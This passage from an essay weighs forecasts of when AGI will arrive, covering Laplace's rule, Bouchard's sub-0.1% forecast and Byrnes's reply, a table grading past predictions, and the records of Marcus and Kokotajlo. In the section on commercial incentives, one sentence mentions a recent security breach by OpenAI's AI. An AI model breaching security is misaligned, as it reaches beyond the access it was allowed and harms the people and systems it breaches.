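AI research began as a field in 1956, so N is 70. The rule gives a 5/76 chance of AGI in the next five years, or about 7%, and a chance of about 25% by 2050. It treats 1960 and 2026 alike, although far more people and computers now work on the problem, so it probably underestimates the near-term chance. These figures don't justify dismissing AGI as a freak event. Williams's argument is stronger against an immediate transformation of the world economy, which has far fewer precedents.

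Williams knows of no decisive reason for scepticism, and he thinks the best reasons show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale, not direction. Responsible sceptics must therefore accept that the believers might be right.

AI also has a long history of failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. But people remember such predictions because they were bold and wrong. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a whole set of milestones from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and found that the researchers had predicted six too early and six too late.

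Commercial incentives are a better reason to discount what company leaders say. Companies that need hundreds of billions of dollars benefit if investors believe AGI is near. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who denied that a recent security breach by OpenAI's AI proved this. An incentive doesn't make a claim false, and it has no effect on a proof that Lean has checked. Incentives matter most where a company controls the evidence, as when Anthropic redacted METR's report.

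Forecasters also select themselves, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of forecasting it or to spend an hour on a survey about it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 survey in which the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The Institute's panel, recruited for expertise or forecasting record, gave a date 20 years later for a milestone that is no harder.

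### A forecast of less than one in a thousand

Few sceptical forecasts include a number, but in October 2025 Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%. Bouchard uses a strict definition, under which AGI must learn from as few examples as a person does, be at least as reliable, adapt as well to new problems and be as good at producing original ideas.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the forecast was far too confident. Byrnes also expects AGI to come from an approach other than language models, but he thinks it could develop quickly. He argued that a description of the AI of 2025 would have sounded absurd in 2018, and that researchers now have much more computing power and better software. Bouchard answered that language models had been developing for seven years without becoming AGI, so even people who expected them to get there in another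 two to seven years were allowing nine to 14 years in total. Bouchard didn't change the forecast, and added that it would be unwise to plan one's life around speculative technology.

This is a good argument for a low probability, but not for one below 0.1%. To hold that forecast, Bouchard has to give every route to AGI less than a 0.1% chance, including scaling current approaches. About a quarter of the AAAI respondents did not call scaling unlikely to work. Laplace's rule gives about 9% for the same seven years.

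Events have also weakened some of Bouchard's reasons. Bouchard suggested asking models to make a new scientific discovery, which none had done despite "trillions of tokens generated", or to play a video game they had never seen. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures and completed almost all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Bouchard also expected no rapid improvement in agents. However, no system has met Bouchard's whole definition, least of all the requirement to learn as much from each example as a person does.

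### Who has been right so far

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month forecasting tournament held in 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43, but the forecasters made the same kind of error repeatedly.

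| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Happened in September 2026 |
| Experts on the Institute's panel, 2025 | 33% on hard programming problems by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
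| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI replaces radiologists by 2021 | Did not happen |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Did not happen |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |

The figures for researchers and for Todd come from Todd, and the programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and OpenAI's model solved one within a year.

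Company leaders mostly made the opposite error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success and four failures among the predictions it had settled by September. However, it tracks the most prominent predictions, which are unlikely to be typical. Todd argues that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. This rule fits Amodei's prediction about code fairly well, at least inside AI companies, but it doesn't fit Musk's or Hinton's. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

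Gary Marcus's record is mixed. His best-known essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. As a forecast of what AI would be able to do, the title was wrong. The essay's narrower claim, that larger networks alone wouldn't be reliable and that AI would need to manipulate symbols, has held up better, since current models still invent facts and the best ones use code and proof checkers. Marcus judged AI's prospects in mathematics poorly. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in the subject, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", Todd reports.

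Marcus has also made bets that others can settle. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027. The list includes turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check and learning a new video game within hours, both of which now look feasible. It also includes writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and a screenplay worthy of an Oscar. Marcus wins if AI fails at any three tasks, so he could win even if he is wrong about mathematics.

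Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction". When Kokotajlo moved his predicted dates later, Marcus declared the matter settled in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. The November forecast reversed the postponement, but only the events of 2027 can show whether Marcus was wrong about the scenario.

Kokotajlo has the best-known record on the other side. In 2021, before ChatGPT, he wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Williams judges that it has held up surprisingly well, although it overestimated how effective AI propaganda would be. *AI 2027* has done less well on timing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, events that the scenario fits into a year take 16 months. They were grading their own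 predictions, but they used a less flattering averaging method than they could have.

### From test scores to AGI

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted recent test scores about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that a good record of predicting capabilities isn't strong evidence about when AGI will arrive, since people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about what will follow from them.

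Kokotajlo himself has called *AI 2027* more speculative than his 2021 scenario. The 2021 scenario mostly extended existing trends, whereas *AI 2027* depends on predicting what happens once AI does the research, and there are no past cases to learn from. Success at extending trends is only weak evidence of skill at predicting something without precedent.

The forecasting errors in mathematics and programming aren't independent. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks improved both, so a forecaster who underestimated that method would have been wrong about all of the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the programming test. These errors are a good reason to think the panel's dates are too late for abilities that a computer can check. They are weaker evidence about how soon AI will learn a job from experience or judge which research is worth doing, because hardly any of the predictions settled so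 far were about either.
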